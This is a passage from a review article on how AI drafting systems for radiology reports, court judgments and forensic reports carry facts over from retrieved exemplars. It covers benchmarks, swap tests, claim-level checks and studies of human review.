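On 2,058 test studies, *STRIVE* had a finding-level F1 of 0.620, compared with 0.515 for the best competing system. Its precision was 0.581, so about 42% of the positive findings in its drafts were not in the radiologists' reports. The paper nonetheless presents this precision as a sign that the system doesn't introduce unsupported findings.

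STRIVE scored 0.394 for agreement on changes since the previous scan, about twice the best competitor's 0.193. The paper introduced this measure, which checks only the changes that the radiologist mentioned, so inventing a change in another finding does not lower a draft's score. STRIVE deliberately adds a change label to every disease it marks as present.

The paper also tested the system with parts removed or replaced.

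| Version | Finding-level F1 | Agreement on changes | Word overlap (BLEU-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.620 | 0.394 | 0.466 |
| No model for changes over time | 0.622 | 0.148 | 0.452 |
| No severity or location | 0.615 | 0.346 | 0.454 |
| No final check | 0.615 | 0.338 | 0.464 |
| Previous report instead of first draft | 0.610 | 0.404 | 0.381 |

None of these tests removed the exemplars, the rarity weights or the style-only instruction, so the results can't show whether the instruction prevents carry-over. Much of the radiologist-like wording probably came from the first draft, because replacing that draft sharply lowered word overlap even though the exemplars stayed in the prompt.

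One of the paper's examples shows how details can enter a report without being checked against the structured state. The final report mentions a raised right hemidiaphragm (the muscle under the lung) that the radiologist did not report. The sentence matches the output of the model that supplies STRIVE's first drafts. None of the fourteen labels covers the diaphragm, so the state had no entry that could contradict the sentence. A catheter type or an old operation copied from an exemplar could reach the final report in the same way.

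A proper test of the instruction would compare drafts written with no exemplars, with ordinary exemplars and with exemplars labeled style-only, and count the facts in each draft that appear in the exemplars but not in the case file. Until then, relying on the wording alone would be unwise, especially since a similar instruction to use only the evidence failed in a phone-forensics study (see "Checking a draft against its case").

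### Retrieving phrases instead of reports

Another approach is to keep most of the exemplar out of the prompt. In *RA-RRG*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 243,064 short phrases from old chest X-ray reports, such as "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart), and instructed it to leave out comparisons with earlier scans. For a new X-ray, the system retrieves the phrases that best match the image, and GPT-4o turns them into a report.

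The researchers mainly wanted to prevent false comparisons. A system that has seen only one image can't justify writing "the effusion is unchanged", but old reports are full of such sentences. "Unchanged" appeared in 73.46% of the drafts when the researchers retrieved whole sentences, and in 0.03% when they retrieved phrases. With phrases, "increased" still appeared in 19.10% of the drafts, although about a third of its uses were in a phrase that can describe a single image.

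The method did much less to reduce other false findings. With phrases instead of sentences, average recall across the fourteen conditions rose from 0.557 to 0.599, but precision stayed at about 0.49. Precision for a wider range of clinical terms rose slightly, from 0.311 to 0.334. Overall F1 was 0.585, close to M4CXR's 0.581. M4CXR is a model trained to write reports directly from X-rays.

The phrases are still statements about other patients. The retrieval model selects them to describe what it has detected in the new image, and they are the only evidence GPT-4o receives. Joining the retrieved phrases without rewriting gave an F1 of 0.588, almost the same as the finished reports. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the writing step can't correct retrieval errors and that no radiologist reviewed the drafts.

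The paper describes one draft as "accurate, concise, and hallucination-free", but the draft states that the left lung appears clear. The radiologist had reported cloudy areas in the middle and lower parts of that lung. The draft also contradicts itself by describing a partial collapse in the same lung. It does avoid false comparisons with an earlier scan, the problem the method was built to solve.

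*STRIVE* handles comparisons differently because it has the patient's previous X-ray and report. In general, a system should allow the word "unchanged" only when the list of findings has two dated entries to compare.

### Marking where each detail came from

*NEUROSYMB-MRG* (Fu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records where individual details come from. The system predicts clinical concepts from a chest X-ray and combines them with logical rules. For example, if two concepts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a simple rule that requires both gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The results fill about 120 sentence templates, which have slots for details such as side, region and size.

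The system also retrieves five fragments of old reports and can use them to fill slots. It marks each slot as rule-derived or retrieval-derived and adds a confidence score. If a retrieved fragment strongly contradicts a rule, the system leaves the slot for a clinician to review.

These marks would make some carry-over easy to spot. If the word "left" came from another patient's report, the mark on its slot would show that. But a retrieved detail that contradicts nothing can still enter the draft. A stricter system would use retrieved text only for wording, never for facts about the patient.

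Fu and colleagues report better factual consistency, but they measured only text overlap. Removing retrieval lowered BLEU-1 from 0.487 to 0.459, and removing the contradiction check lowered it to 0.475. Neither result shows whether the marks were correct or helped a clinician find errors.

### Blanks, templates and opposite conclusions

One simpler way to limit what an exemplar can contribute is to blank out its facts, so that report A's impression becomes "[Presence or absence] of pulmonary embolism, [location]". The model would fill the blanks from the list of findings and write "not recorded" where the list lacks the information. This is a reasonable proposal, but none of the medical or legal studies described so far tested it.

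The closest test, Liu and Chang's *Writing Like the Best* (2025), used much lower-stakes texts: Wikipedia articles, event descriptions and university profiles. Its system turned each sentence of an exemplar into questions, replaced the old subject's name with the new one, and answered the questions from sources on the new subject. It dropped answers in which the model had little confidence. The method outperformed the alternatives tested, though language models did most of the grading.

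This method could remove the conclusion from a negative exemplar. Report A's "No pulmonary embolism" would become "Is there a pulmonary embolism?", which doesn't favor either answer. But report A would not produce a question about strain on the heart, so its omissions could still carry over to the new report. A medical report should also state which questions went unanswered, whereas a university profile can leave them out.

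A blank template contains no other patient's facts. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tested four models on one chest X-ray, using a template with three optional sections that did not apply. All four found the main abnormality and followed the headings. The developer's model and GPT-5.4 also left out the optional sections, as the template required. A single case chosen by the developer is little evidence of reliability.

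Templates can also introduce unsupported statements. This template called for a statement of normality in each remaining section that had no positive finding, so an abnormality the model missed would be reported as normal. It would be safer to write "normal" only when the list of findings marks the abnormality as absent.

*EpiGuard* (2026) describes a system for infectious-disease warnings that uses different templates depending on whether historical data is absent, sparse or abundant. When there is no historical data, a check keeps unsupported numerical forecasts out of the report. A radiology system could similarly leave out the comparison section when the patient has no earlier scan.

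Finally, a developer could show examples with opposite conclusions, such as reports A and D. The word after "Impression:" would then differ between them, which should weaken the model's tendency to copy "No". None of the systems described here tested this. Including report D would also add facts about another patient, and the model could copy its positive conclusion for someone who has no clot. Adding it might therefore reduce missed embolisms but increase false positives, so a fair test would have to count both.

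## Court judgments, where similar cases are also authority

Courts often have good reason to look at how earlier cases ended. An earlier judgment may have settled what a statute means, and people who commit similar crimes should usually receive similar sentences. A system that drafts judgments therefore has to use more than the form of similar cases. This makes carry-over harder to recognize than in radiology, where a system can safely ignore the conclusions of archived reports because another patient's clot has no bearing on the present scan.

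### What an earlier judgment can support

In an invented example, a first-time offender broke into a home and stole jewelry. The system retrieves a judgment on another burglar, who had a previous conviction and received 24 months in prison. Like any exemplar, this judgment can guide the draft's layout but can't show what the new defendant stole or whether they have a criminal record. It can also supply the earlier court's explanation of the burglary statute, which is reference knowledge.

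The 24-month sentence is harder to classify because it belongs to another defendant but also indicates how courts punish burglary. To use it properly, the model has to compare the two cases. If the other defendant's previous conviction explains the 24 months, a first offender should probably receive less. The model can arrive at the same number by copying or by reasoning, so a reader can tell which it did only if the draft sets out the comparison.

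The weight of an earlier judgment also depends on the legal system. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a higher court's ruling on a point of law generally binds the courts below it. A draft that ignores a binding ruling is legally wrong even if all its facts are right. A court can still decline to follow the ruling if the present case differs in a legally relevant way. Embedding similarity doesn't show which court issued a judgment or whether a later court overturned it, so a system for these courts would need to record both.

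In civil-law systems, the written code is the main authority and similar cases mostly serve as guidance. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) places China, Germany and Japan in this group. A draft for these courts has to rest on the right statute, and a similar case can't replace it.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, while the judges were strongly affected by sympathy but not by precedent. The experiment supplied a relevant precedent, so it didn't test whether a model can recognize when a search has returned an irrelevant one.

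### Writing a full judgment from the facts

JuDGE is a benchmark that tests how well systems draft Chinese criminal judgments. A system receives the facts of a case, which average about 650 Chinese characters, and writes the whole judgment, including the reasoning, charges, sentence and fine. The benchmark has 2,004 cases for training and 501 for testing. It also provides two collections to search, with 55,348 statutory articles and 103,251 past judgments respectively.

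Su and colleagues score the drafts in four ways. The first is the accuracy of the penalty. If the draft and the real judgment give different prison terms, the score is

1 − (difference between the terms) / (longer term),

which is the same as the shorter term divided by the longer one. If the court gave 10 months and the draft gives 8, the score is 8 / 10 = 0.8. A draft that gives 12.5 months also scores 10 / 12.5 = 0.8, so the average can't show whether a system is too lenient or too harsh. Fines use the same formula.

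The second and third measures are F1 scores for the charges and for the criminal-law articles cited. The fourth compares the wording and meaning of the draft's reasoning and result with those of the real judgment.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger of the two general-purpose chat models tested. The last column is METEOR, a text-overlap score that allows for synonyms.

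| Method | Prison term | Fine | Charges (F1) | Articles cited (F1) | Overlap in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.666 | 0.508 | 0.924 | 0.624 | 0.506 |
| Example judgments in the prompt | 0.673 | 0.510 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 0.544 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.660 | 0.551 | 0.952 | 0.774 | 0.622 |
| Fine-tuning with retrieval | 0.680 | 0.551 | 0.961 | 0.773 | 0.608 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the citations, but no method changed the prison-term score by more than 0.02. Adding retrieval to fine-tuning made little further difference. Su and colleagues tested four models with and without retrieval, which raised the prison-term score for three and lowered it for one. They write that retrieval consistently gave the best results on charges, but it lowered the F1 score on charges from 0.966 to 0.943 for one of the four models.

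The retrieval system supplied ten statutory articles and two past judgments together. Su and colleagues did not test the two sources separately, so the gains may have come from the statutes alone. The earlier *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) gives more direct support for using similar cases. Its predictions got worse when precedents were removed and improved when more were added. In that study too, prison terms were harder to predict than charges or statutes.

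Two models trained on legal text did very badly with example judgments in the prompt. For one of them, HanFei, F1 for charges fell from 0.865 with a plain prompt to 0.112 with examples, and the prison-term score fell from 0.490 to 0.064. Su and colleagues examined the drafts and found that these models often copied parts of the examples and neglected the facts of the new case. The scoring program gave zeros to drafts it couldn't parse, so bad formatting may explain some of the fall. After fine-tuning on the task, HanFei's F1 for charges was 0.935.

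The high scores for charges also call for caution. The facts in JuDGE come from finished judgments, written after the court has weighed the evidence and reached a verdict, so they can reveal the outcome. In the paper's example, the facts state that the defendant "defrauded" the victim, and the charge is fraud. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) measured this problem in UK employment cases. A model trained only on 200 short phrases that gave away the outcome had an F1 of 56.07 out of 100, close to the 62.27 of a model trained on the full text. A real drafting system would have to start with evidence that nobody had yet sorted into findings.

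### A preliminary conclusion drafted with a similar case in view

Wu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *JUSTICE*, argue that systems like the one in JuDGE skip a step. A judge usually forms a preliminary view of the outcome before writing the judgment, and their system, also called JUSTICE, imitates this. It works in three stages:

1. It retrieves ten statutory articles and the single most similar past case. It extracts that case's facts, charge, statutes, prison term and fine.
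2. One language model reads the new facts, the extracted details and any retrieved articles that the similar case didn't cite. It drafts a preliminary conclusion that contains only the charge, statutes, prison term and fine.
3. A second model writes the full judgment from the new facts, the preliminary conclusion, a blank template and the complete text of the similar case.

In the second model's prompt, the preliminary conclusion is the main reference for the outcome, and the model may refer to the similar case for its "format and judgment process". This resembles the safer order for medical reports, in which the system settles the findings before it uses exemplars for the writing, but JUSTICE has already used the similar case to settle the outcome.

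The table compares the full system with versions that lack one or both of the first two stages, and with Su and colleagues' retrieval method. All used Qwen2.5-7B on the JuDGE test cases.

| Version | Prison term | Fine | Charges (F1) | Articles cited (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full JUSTICE system | 0.709 | 0.597 | 0.968 | 0.794 |
| Su and colleagues' retrieval method | 0.677 | 0.557 | 0.957 | 0.777 |
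| No retrieval | 0.653 | 0.514 | 0.931 | 0.667 |
| No preliminary conclusion | 0.553 | 0.438 | 0.955 | 0.686 |
| Neither | 0.675 | 0.514 | 0.938 | 0.634 |

The full system scored highest on every measure shown. On a second set of 500 cases, its lead over the older retrieval method was larger for prison terms, 0.649 to 0.591. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the preliminary conclusion, because removing it lowered the prison-term score more than any other change did.

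But the version without a preliminary conclusion also did much worse than the version with neither stage, scoring 0.553 against 0.675. Passing the retrieved material straight to the writing model apparently made its sentencing less accurate than giving it none. The same happened with a second language model and on the second set of cases, although one of the gaps was tiny. A plausible explanation is that the writing model copied another defendant's sentence from the retrieved material, because it had no preliminary sentence for its own defendant. Wu and colleagues did not check for this. Su and colleagues' method also gives whole judgments to the writing model and shows no such drop, so the cause may be particular to JUSTICE.

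The preliminary conclusion can inherit the similar case's outcome because the system is designed to reason by analogy. The prompt instructs the first model to predict the sentence from the facts "combined with similar cases" and the statutory standards, and to consider the fines in those cases. When Wu and colleagues withheld the similar case's charge, accuracy on charges fell most, which suggests that the model was relying on it. Relying on the similar case often helps, since similar facts usually lead to the same charge, but it becomes a problem when that case had a heavier sentence for a reason that doesn't apply to the new defendant.

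A single case also can't show a range of sentences. If five comparable burglaries led to sentences of 6, 7, 8, 8 and 24 months, a judge who saw all five would recognize the 24 months as unusual, but JUSTICE would have only one of them to use.

In the paper's example, two men broke into a home and stole jewelry, and the court sentenced the defendant to 6 months and a fine of 2,000 yuan. Su and colleagues' method gave 10 months and 3,000 yuan. JUSTICE's preliminary conclusion was 7 months and 2,000 yuan, which Wu and colleagues describe as highly accurate. The example doesn't include the judgments either system retrieved, so a reader can't tell whether those judgments led to the extra months.

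A short preliminary conclusion gives a judge something to correct before the system writes several pages of reasoning to support it. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the preliminary conclusion with the real outcome improved the final judgments. The system could make this check more useful by drafting two preliminary conclusions, one from the facts and statutes alone and one with the similar case added. If they gave 7 and 14 months, the judge would know that the similar case had doubled the sentence and could consider whether the increase was justified.

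### Judgments that look better than they are

Scores on charges and sentences don't show whether the reasoning is sound. In *CaseGen*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) had experts judge the reasoning more directly. Their benchmark uses 500 Chinese cases for four tasks: writing the defense statement, the facts, the legal reasoning and the result. To write the facts, the model starts from the evidence and both sides' claims, which is closer to a court's real work than starting from finished findings, as in JuDGE. The evidence is still tidier than in a real case, because legal experts reconstructed it from the judgment and left out anything that might be false.

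Three qualified legal experts rated the work of three models on 50 of the cases. Their twelve average ratings ranged from 4.16 to 6.02 out of 10, and only one was above 6. Each task began with the real text from the earlier stages, so a mistake in the facts could not carry over into the reasoning. A system that wrote all the parts itself would probably do worse. Li and colleagues did not retrieve similar cases, so the ratings do not show whether exemplars would have helped.

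The experts' ratings correlated only weakly with two automatic measures, ROUGE-L (0.264) and BERTScore (0.239), which compares meaning using embeddings. JuDGE and JUSTICE both use BERTScore to measure similarity to the real judgment, so a high score on that measure is weak evidence that a generated judgment is good. GPT-4o's ratings correlated much more strongly with the experts' ratings, at 0.726.

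*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Only legal provisions bind the Chamber's members. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on a set of facts and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. The models could search past rulings, summaries of case law and a commentary on procurement law, while the human candidates relied on their own knowledge. Both the official examining committee and GPT-4o graded the models' work.

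| Model | Legal provisions, out of 30 | Language and style, out of 10 | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 7 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 0 | 3 | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed and scored zero for their use of legal provisions. GPT-4.1's draft looked so professional that the committee at first thought it legally valid. On closer reading, the committee found that it quoted irrelevant or misapplied past rulings and addressed a legal problem the case didn't contain. This looks like borrowed argument, one of the four forms of carry-over described in "How example reports put facts and conclusions into a new report", but Karp and colleagues did not trace the invented problem to a particular ruling. Each model wrote one judgment on one case, always with retrieval, so the exam can't show whether the rulings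 helped or did harm.

GPT-4o gave every draft 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, although it had the correct legal analysis to compare the drafts with. This may still be consistent with the CaseGen result, because a correlation can be high even if a grader gives every draft far too many points, as long as it ranks the better drafts higher. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o's total scores also didn't distinguish the weakest draft from the others.

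The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones still make mistakes with legal sources. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested systems including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult questions about Chinese law, and let them search for statutes and cases. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct answers had at least one substantive legal error in their reasoning. The researchers looked for errors such as citing a real source for something it doesn't support and inventing facts about the case. A language model graded the answers. The researchers also deliberately kept hard questions, so ordinary cases may produce fewer errors.

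### Testing whether a heavier sentence carries over

A direct test would hold the new defendant's facts fixed and change only the similar cases. This is a legal version of the general swap test in "Checking a draft against its case". For the invented burglary, the tester would make two copies of the earlier judgment that differed only in the sentence, 8 months in one and 24 in the other. The system would draft a judgment with each copy. The share of the change that reached the draft is

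carry-over of sentence = (change in the drafted sentence) / (change in the similar case's sentence).

If the drafts gave 8 and 12 months, the result would be (12 − 8) / (24 − 8) = 0.25. A result of 0 would mean the similar case's sentence had no effect on the drafts, and 1 would mean the whole difference carried over to them. JuDGE's penalty score would be a poor substitute, because it can stay the same when a sentence shifts from too lenient to too harsh.

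A small shift could be legitimate, because the altered sentence is also information about how courts punish burglary. The tester should therefore run a second version, with a real case in which the burglar received 24 months because of a previous conviction. A system that then raised the first offender's sentence would be ignoring the difference between the cases. The tester should also check whether the previous conviction had entered the draft. A third version could change the sentence in an unrelated case, such as a tax fraud, which should have no effect. For JUSTICE, measuring the shift in both the preliminary conclusion and the final judgment would help show which stage caused it.

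A non-exhaustive search found no version of this test on court sentences. The closest study it found covers refund, warranty and insurance claims. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 65 requests that were close calls, giving them a written policy and three past cases nearly identical to each request. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions in the three cases from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points.

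Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1 points. Warning it that the records might be wrong reduced the effect more, to 21.8 points. When a keyword search chose the past cases, reversing all the stored decisions still moved DeepSeek's approvals by 24.9 points toward the reversed decisions.

Four of the seven models tested followed the recorded decisions, including the smallest Claude and GPT models. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the largest model of either family. This matters for courts because confidentiality may require them to run smaller models on their own computers, as Wu and colleagues point out.

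Deleting the outcomes from similar cases may not solve the problem. Yao and colleagues also removed the decisions and compared two sets of past cases, one whose facts called for approval and one whose facts called for denial. All six Claude and GPT models approved the new request less often after seeing the cases that called for approval, by 13 to 41 points. A guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes seemed to have a weak claim next to one who had no running water at all. A system that drafts court judgments might similarly propose a lighter sentence after retrieving very serious burglaries, even if it never saw the sentences in those cases.

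These results may not transfer directly to sentencing. Yao and colleagues wrote the near-copies themselves, and a real archive will rarely contain such close matches. When the near-copies were of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek fell to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. But a prison term can shift by a month or two in almost any case, whereas an approval can change only if the decision is close.

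A judge who reviews the draft may not fully correct a shifted sentence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts a 2006 experiment in which experienced legal professionals moved their sentences toward numbers they had rolled with dice. A number in a well-written draft could easily influence a judge in a similar way, so it would be safer for judges to write down their own sentence before they read the system's.

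## Checking a draft against its case

A draft can describe another patient's catheter or another defendant's sentence and still read like good expert writing. To find these errors, a reviewer must compare the draft with the case evidence one statement at a time. This comparison shows which statements are wrong but not where they came from, so a developer who wants to measure how much carries over from the example reports also needs experiments that change those reports or the case.

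### The claim-level check

A claim-level check has four steps:

1. Split the draft into claims, each of which states one fact.
2. Search the case evidence for anything that bears on each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted, overstated or unsupported. An overstated claim goes further than the evidence or drops a necessary qualification. An unsupported claim lacks enough evidence, but nothing in the file contradicts it.
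4. Work in the opposite direction, from the case evidence to the draft, and list the important facts that the draft omits.

Suppose a system writes this about the patient in the invented CT case: "Embolism in the right lung, without strain on the right heart. Small left effusion. No history of embolism." The check would give these labels:

| Claim | Case evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The right lung has an embolism | Today's CT shows a filling defect in one small artery there | Supported |
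| The right heart is not under strain | Nobody recorded this | Unsupported |
| There is a small left effusion | Today's CT shows no effusion on either side | Contradicted |
| The patient has never had an embolism | A CT in March showed none | Overstated |

The draft also fails to mention that the lungs have no nodules, which only the fourth step would reveal.

An unsupported claim may still be true, so the radiologist should look at the scan again before deleting a sentence that says the patient's heart is fine.

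Splitting can introduce errors too. If a draft says that a filling defect "probably" reflects a clot, a careless split could drop "probably", and the reviewer would then mark a careful sentence as overstated.

### A trial on phone evidence

*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applied a check of this kind to six reports on the contents of mobile phones. Three inexpensive or older models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-235B) each wrote one report on each of two cases.

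The first case used a public set of Android 13 test data. The models received 2,192 evidence records, and the researchers chose 27 facts that a complete report should contain. The second case used 65 records, mostly technical, from an LG phone belonging to one of the researchers. The researchers had decided beforehand that none of these records justified a reportable finding.

The prompt required the models to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation and state any limitations. It contained no example reports, so none of the errors can have carried over from one.

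The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims and labeled each one. They excluded text that made no factual claim.

| Label | Public data | LG phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 416 | 8 | 424 |
| Unsupported | 125 | 38 | 163 |
| Contradicted | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Overstated or incomplete | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Excluded | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| All claims | 547 | 65 | 612 |

Without the 17 excluded claims, 595 remain, of which 424 (71%) were supported. Only four of the 171 faulty claims contradicted the evidence, so a program that looked only for contradictions would have missed the other 167.

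On the public data, all three models reported all 27 required facts, but none gave all the valid citations the researchers required. Gemini gave 168 of 189, Qwen gave 145 of 189, and Llama gave none of 135. A reviewer who checked only for missing facts would have found no problem with Llama's report.

The correct report on the LG phone would have said that the evidence supported no findings. Instead, the models made 48 factual claims, 38 of which were unsupported. Das and colleagues explain that the models often read too much into technical records. A file or timestamp doesn't show who used the phone or why. Qwen made 20 unsupported claims and Gemini made 15. Llama made only three because most of its report contained no factual claims.

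The LG case was a deliberate stress test. The researchers decided what counted as reportable and labeled the claims. Their first two rounds of labeling agreed on 494 of the 612 claims (81%), and they then settled the rest. Each model wrote only one report per case, so the results don't establish which model is best, but they show that telling a model to use only the evidence is not enough, at least for models like these.

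### Citations that pass for the wrong reason

Citations make a claim-level check faster because the reviewer knows where to look. Mayfield and colleagues built an evaluation framework, ARGUE, around citations. For each report request, a person writes "nuggets", each a question that a good report should answer together with its acceptable answers, and lists the documents that support each answer.

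Recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers with a suitable citation. Precision is the share of scored sentences that have accurate citations. In the worked example, a 16-sentence report about two films answered three of five nuggets, for a recall of 0.6. Its precision was 1.0, but only five sentences were scored. The calculation left out the other eleven, including four that needed a citation and had none.

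If the documents don't contain requested information, the framework lets the evaluator create a nugget for its absence. For the CT patient, the question "Is the right heart under strain?" would have the answer "not recorded", and a draft would earn credit for including that answer.

But the framework assumes that the documents are truthful and that any document in the collection is a legitimate source. If the collection included the exemplars, a draft that cited report A for "No pulmonary embolism" would pass, because report A contains that statement, even though it describes a different patient. A measure such as Samanta's citation coverage is even weaker, because it only counts citation markers.

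An evaluator could prevent this error by giving every source a case number and a date. A statement about the patient could then cite only that patient's records, and a program could check this by comparing case numbers, without a language model.

The date matters because even the right patient's file can contain outdated findings. The March CT report was correct that this patient had no embolism then, but a draft that cited it for today's conclusion would pass the case-number check and still be wrong.

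Mayfield and colleagues also say that their framework is better suited to reports that inform an analyst than to reports that produce new analysis. The framework therefore leaves out much of what makes an expert report difficult. A psychologist's opinion on whether a defendant is competent to stand trial doesn't appear in any source document, so nobody can check it by looking up a citation.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organized by a US government standards agency, used this approach in its 2025 report-writing track, RAGTIME. Systems wrote reports with citations, drawing on about one million English news articles. People graded the short reports, and a language model graded the long ones. The two main scores were nugget coverage and sentence support, the share of sentences backed up by the documents they cite.

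*WueRAG at RAGTIME 2025*, by Wunderle, Schubert and colleagues, describes the system that ranked first in English. Across the 16 topics graded by the time of the official release, its sentence support was 0.734 and its nugget coverage was 0.325, so it left out about two-thirds of the required information. Its F1, which combines the two scores, was 0.421.

The system deleted every sentence that lacked a valid citation marker, yet about a quarter of the remaining sentences failed the support test. The filter checked only that a citation existed, not that the cited document supported the sentence. It also seems to have deleted everything the system wrote on three of the 122 topics. Wunderle and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering can reduce coverage. In a medical report, deleting a true finding because it lacks a citation would be dangerous, so it would be better to flag the sentence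 for a doctor.

### Swapping the exemplars and the case

If a draft wrongly says "No pulmonary embolism", the claim-level check will mark the statement as contradicted, but it won't show whether the model copied the statement from report A or missed the clot on its own. Three experiments can help tell these causes apart.

**A tester can keep the case and swap the exemplars.** The tester drafts the CT report with the negative reports A, B and C in the prompt, then with three reports on patients who had a clot. Each version needs several drafts because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose 12 of 20 drafts exclude an embolism with the negative exemplars and 3 of 20 do so with the positive ones. The difference is 60% − 15% = 45 percentage points. A second batch of 20 drafts with reports A, B and C would show how much of that difference could be chance.

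The tester can also plant an unusual detail in one exemplar, such as a rare type of catheter. If the detail appears in the draft, it almost certainly came from that exemplar. Swapping exemplars can also reveal omissions copied from them. If the draft mentions heart strain only when an embolism report is in the prompt, the negative exemplars were probably causing the draft to leave it out.

A tester can keep exemplar reports A, B and C in the prompt but replace the scan with one from a patient who has no clot. The draft's conclusion should change. A model that writes "No pulmonary embolism" for both patients is right about the second only by luck. A more precise test changes a single fact, such as moving the filling defect from the right lung to the left. The new draft should then differ only in the side it reports.

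In an empty-case test, the tester gives the model the exemplars but no scan, records or findings. A reliable system would refuse to write the report or leave every finding blank. If the model writes "No pulmonary embolism", the statement can't have come from the patient's data. It may have come from the exemplars or from the model's training, since most chest reports are negative. Repeating the test without exemplars helps show which.

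| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| New exemplars, same case | The conclusion changes | The exemplars influenced the conclusion |
| New exemplars, same case | A detail appears only with one exemplar | The detail carried over from that exemplar |
| New exemplars, same case | Only the form changes | There is no sign of carry-over, but the draft may still be wrong |
| New case, same exemplars | The findings match the new case | The model is using the case evidence |
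| New case, same exemplars | The findings stay the same | The model is ignoring the case evidence |
| Empty case | The draft has blanks or the system refuses | The system recognizes that it has no evidence |
| Empty case | Findings appear only with exemplars | The findings carried over |
| Empty case | Findings appear with or without exemplars | The model writes them by habit |

If a system searches with the patient's own findings, the choice of exemplars contains information about the patient. Swapping the exemplars removes that information, so the draft could get worse even if the original contained no carry-over.

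Several published experiments come close to these tests. Two of them kept the case the same and changed the exemplars. Idoko and colleagues used deliberately mismatched reports, and Yao and colleagues used reversed past decisions.

The exemplar-only prompt that Song and colleagues tried was in effect an empty-case test, although they didn't present it as one, and the model wrote full reports anyway. The LG phone case also had no reportable facts, but instead of exemplars it included technical records that could mislead a model. A system that passes with a blank file might still fail with a file full of irrelevant records, so it makes sense to test both.

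### What human reviewers notice

Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) argue in *The detectability paradox* that review by a doctor or other expert, which most developers expect to catch the remaining errors, is becoming a weaker safeguard. They asked four physicians and five medical trainees to judge whether reports in English and French were written by a person or by Phi-4, a small language model. Each reviewer read 100 reports, half of them written by the model. The reviewers were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 98% for a trained classifier.

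The researchers describe a paradox in which better generated reports are harder to identify as machine-written, so errors may spread unnoticed. They conclude that human oversight alone is no longer a reliable safeguard against AI errors.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it tested whether reviewers could identify the author, not whether they could find mistakes. A doctor who uses a drafting system already knows a machine wrote the draft. The classifier also can't distinguish true findings from false ones, and it may do worse on other models' writing, since it learned from Phi-4's.

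In a separate task, the same reviewers compared reports with the structured records behind them and gave the generated ones an average of about 4.6 out of 5. But Rouhizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings don't distinguish a small inaccuracy from a dangerous omission.

A study at the New York hospital system NYU Langone gives better evidence, because doctors there edited the drafts. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), Small, Austrian and colleagues compared two accounts of the hospital stay for each of 100 admissions from December 2023, one written by the patient's doctors and one drafted by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt included examples, but the researchers didn't test whether the examples' content carried over into the drafts.

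Ten resident physicians (doctors in training) read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each version without knowing who had written it. They changed an average of 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text.

Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, with two judging each pair. They rated the AI versions as more complete and found no significant difference in overall quality. But they judged the physicians' version freer of invented or erroneous statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. The physicians' version was only slightly better in 43 of the 52, so most of the extra errors seem to have been minor.

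Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better. The residents may also, or instead, have overlooked errors because the drafts read well. The senior physicians saw the texts only after editing, so any errors they noticed had already passed a review. The researchers raise this concern themselves and call the result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors.

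A smaller result suggests that experience helps reviewers catch false statements. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but the physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes they wrote by hand. The paper suggests that those items were unimportant. But a reviewer who tends to overlook the same things as the model would miss its omissions, so a checklist may be safer than a second reading.

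After the NYU Langone study, the hospital and the software company Epic linked every fact in a draft summary to the clinical note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Automation bias means trusting a machine's output too readily. William Small, the study's lead author, told the magazine that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. The hospital was also planning a randomized trial of the tool's effect on note quality and writing time.

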